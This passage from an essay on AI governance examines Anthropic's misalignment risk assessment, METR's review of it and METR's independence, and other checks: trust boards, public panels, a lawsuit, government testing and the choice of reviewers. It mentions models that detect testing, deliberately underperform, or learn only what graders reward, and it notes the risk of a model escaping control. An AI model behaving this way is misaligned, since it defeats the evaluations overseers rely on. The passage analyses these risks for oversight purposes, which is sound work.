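Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

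Combining different kinds of evidence works only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each miss a severely misaligned model 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both fail because the model can detect when it is being tested, that figure stays near 20%. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment. It also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude can hardly judge a model from its own family independently.

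### What METR saw and concluded

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had shared other material as well for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR still had to assume that the company gave many of its answers in good faith.

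The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public therefore knows that the missing examples count against Anthropic, but not how strongly.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

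This second doubt should make the verdict much less reassuring. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If reviewers would rate the risk "low" 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If their methods missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same rating would reduce it to below 3%.

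METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and relied less on safeguards or alignment training. It is usually easier to show that a model can't do something than that it wouldn't. A model that keeps failing at long, difficult tasks probably can't run a secret operation, unless it is failing on purpose. But if a model behaves well in tests, it may only have learned what its graders reward, as the reward-seeking experiments suggest.

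The reason for a low rating determines how long the rating will last. The next table shows the product of three made-up probabilities for each of two developers.

| | Developer relying on limited capability | Developer relying on alignment and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is severely misaligned | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards then fail | 50% | 10% |
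| Overall risk | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Overall risk once a model is certainly capable | 5% | 0.1% |

Both developers could honestly report the same low risk today, but a more capable model would raise the risk a hundredfold for one and only double it for the other. METR considers Anthropic closer to the developer in the left column.

The limits of AI models' capabilities are also becoming a weaker reason for confidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR published its assessment of the July models 97 days after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model.

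### How independent is METR?

The table applies much the same standard of independence to two METR reviews as to a ward's advocate in research involving children. The first is METR's October review, and the second is its larger November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
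| Who paid? | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| What could METR see? | The internal risk report | Also test scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests |
| Who controlled publication? | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | METR controlled its conclusions, and Anthropic could redact the evidence |
| Could METR stop a release? | No | No |

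METR is the most financially independent of these reviewers. It relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that the companies normally sell. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, has acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was still open to donations from the companies' employees, which it now refuses.

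Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because free tokens from Anthropic could be worth millions of dollars, METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

AI companies can't avoid giving reviewers some free tokens, since nobody can test a model without using it. But some companies also give METR free access for its other research, and a reviewer might be reluctant to lose that. A public fund could pay for the research access, so that companies supply only what each review needs.

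Anthropic chooses its reviewers, which is a harder problem because it can bias the results even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose ten equally competent groups study the same evidence, and seven judge the risk low while three judge it high. A developer that invites back only the groups it found reasonable will get favourable reviews. In the notation of the kitchen example, every reviewer's w is zero, but the developer has picked the ones whose honest estimate E suits it.

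METR's record suggests that it is willing to challenge the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, the second to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

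*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another disagreement. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company thought it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reviewer who saw only the public report could not have found this discrepancy.

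However, the public still has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible safety concern, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason, so outsiders cannot tell which motive decided any particular redaction. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

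Anthropic loosened its terms on 15 October. Six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and the company cannot veto their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants public accountability for decisions whose evidence it cannot fully publish, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

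Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but not the same authority. Gyges points out that bank supervisors work for the government and that a bank cannot send them away.

METR also cannot stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right that a rigid rule would sometimes stop the wrong model, but the company now decides when to be flexible.

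### Boards charged with the public's interest

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body that is supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the terms the company described in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. They can change who decides about a release but do not make that decision themselves. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors in consultation with the company. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' agreement.

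The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee could halt a release. But the foundation also owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and most of its directors also sat on the company's board. Stopping a profitable model could therefore reduce the money the foundation has for its charitable work.

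The trust is better placed than the foundation on money but less well placed to stop a release. The public has no say in who sits on either body.

### What could count as the public's assent?

More than a billion people use AI, but using a chatbot is not assent to the risk that a later model escapes control, and people who don't use one bear that risk too. The pediatricians' standard for assent is a better test than use because it covers what people understand as well as whether they are willing.

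Opinion surveys mostly measure directly whether people are willing to accept AI's risks. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. This is fairly clear evidence that most US adults oppose putting speed ahead of safety. It doesn't show what risks they would accept, or in return for what.

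People may also expect a different future from the one developers are planning for. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff could be overconfident, but if they are right, most of the public does not know what to expect and has a less capable technology in mind when answering questions about risk.

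A randomly chosen panel would come closer to public assent. A few hundred people could spend several weekends hearing from developers and their critics, answer questions that test their understanding, and then vote on what conditions a developer should meet. The panel could not bind everyone else, but its refusal would be much harder to dismiss as uninformed. It would need to see some of the evidence that Anthropic redacted, or at least a summary by someone who had seen it.

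Public comment reaches more people but attracts those with the strongest views. The White House received over 10,000 comments on its AI plan in 2025. A US agency making a binding rule normally has to answer significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it does not. Amsterdam had no such obligation to its welfare recipients. No US law requires a developer to seek public comment before training a more dangerous model, although some researchers must do so before a study on children.

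Legislators are also proxies, so a law is closer to official permission than to agreement by the people affected. It still has more authority than a company's choice of reviewer, because voters can remove the legislators who passed it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require any outsider to approve a model.

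Developers also help to write these laws. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53. Calvin complained that the company had since given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Companies have knowledge that legislators need, but a proxy that drafts the limits on its own power has a conflict of interest. Even a well-drafted American law gives no say to people in other countries, who would also be harmed in any catastrophe.

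### Asking a court to say no

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

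Unlike METR, a court can order a company to hand over documents and to stop. The leaders' public warnings that the danger is serious also make it hard for a company to argue in court that it is imaginary. The companies can reply that warning about a technology does not mean they handle it carelessly, and that less careful rivals would carry on if they stopped.

California's unfair competition law may not suit the complaint well. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, and the worst harm in this case has not happened. The nonprofits also appointed themselves to speak for the public. The case is about whether the companies broke the law, so a loss would not show that the public had agreed to the risk.

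### A government check that the public cannot see

The US government has begun to examine models too. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

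Government officials do not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and they have shown that they can take a model off the market. But by early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Without the criteria or the results, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are stopping dangerous models, approving them too easily or punishing companies they dislike. Some secrecy is reasonable because test results could show criminals what a model can do, but that reason hardly applies to the framework's rules or the number of models it has covered.

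A check before release also comes too late for some risks. In its August report, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. The company was already using Model 2 internally without having released it. The examination would need to start when staff first get access to a model.

### Who should choose the reviewer?

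Letting developers choose their reviewers has produced results quickly. Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, and METR's team had started by the middle of October, without a new law. Anthropic's researchers could explain what their figures meant, and a company may talk more openly to a reviewer it trusts than to an official who can punish it. Few people have the necessary skills, and elizabethbarnes says that the salaries AI companies offer make it hard even for METR to recruit. A government agency offering civil-service pay would probably find it harder.

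The drawback is that the public gets a review only when a developer wants one, from a reviewer the developer likes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that publishing the evidence and methods would make it much harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly evaluators. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster development than company employees do, could then judge the reasoning for themselves. This is a strong argument for disclosure, but disclosure depends on the developer's agreement as long as the developer controls the redactions.

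A publicly appointed reviewer could have a legal right of access and a duty to disclose. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and order a company to withdraw a model. The drawbacks of public appointment are slower hiring, more people who could leak secrets, and the risk that politicians pressure the reviewer. The American framework shows that a public body may tell the public nothing, so a law would have to spell out the duty to disclose.

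The two approaches can use the same experts. A public body could choose each developer's reviewer from a list of qualified groups, probably including METR, and pay the reviewer from a levy on all developers. Developers would no longer choose their reviewers, and the expertise would stay in the existing groups. The law could guarantee reviewers access from a model's first internal use, and someone with no tie to either side, such as a judge with technical advisers, could settle disputes over redactions.

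Redactions could also expire after a year or two, because AI research moves so fast that most of what would help a rival today will be common knowledge by then. Reviewers could then publish the evidence, except anything that would still help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Publication would come too late to change the decision about the model, but reviewers would know from the start that other scientists would check their work.
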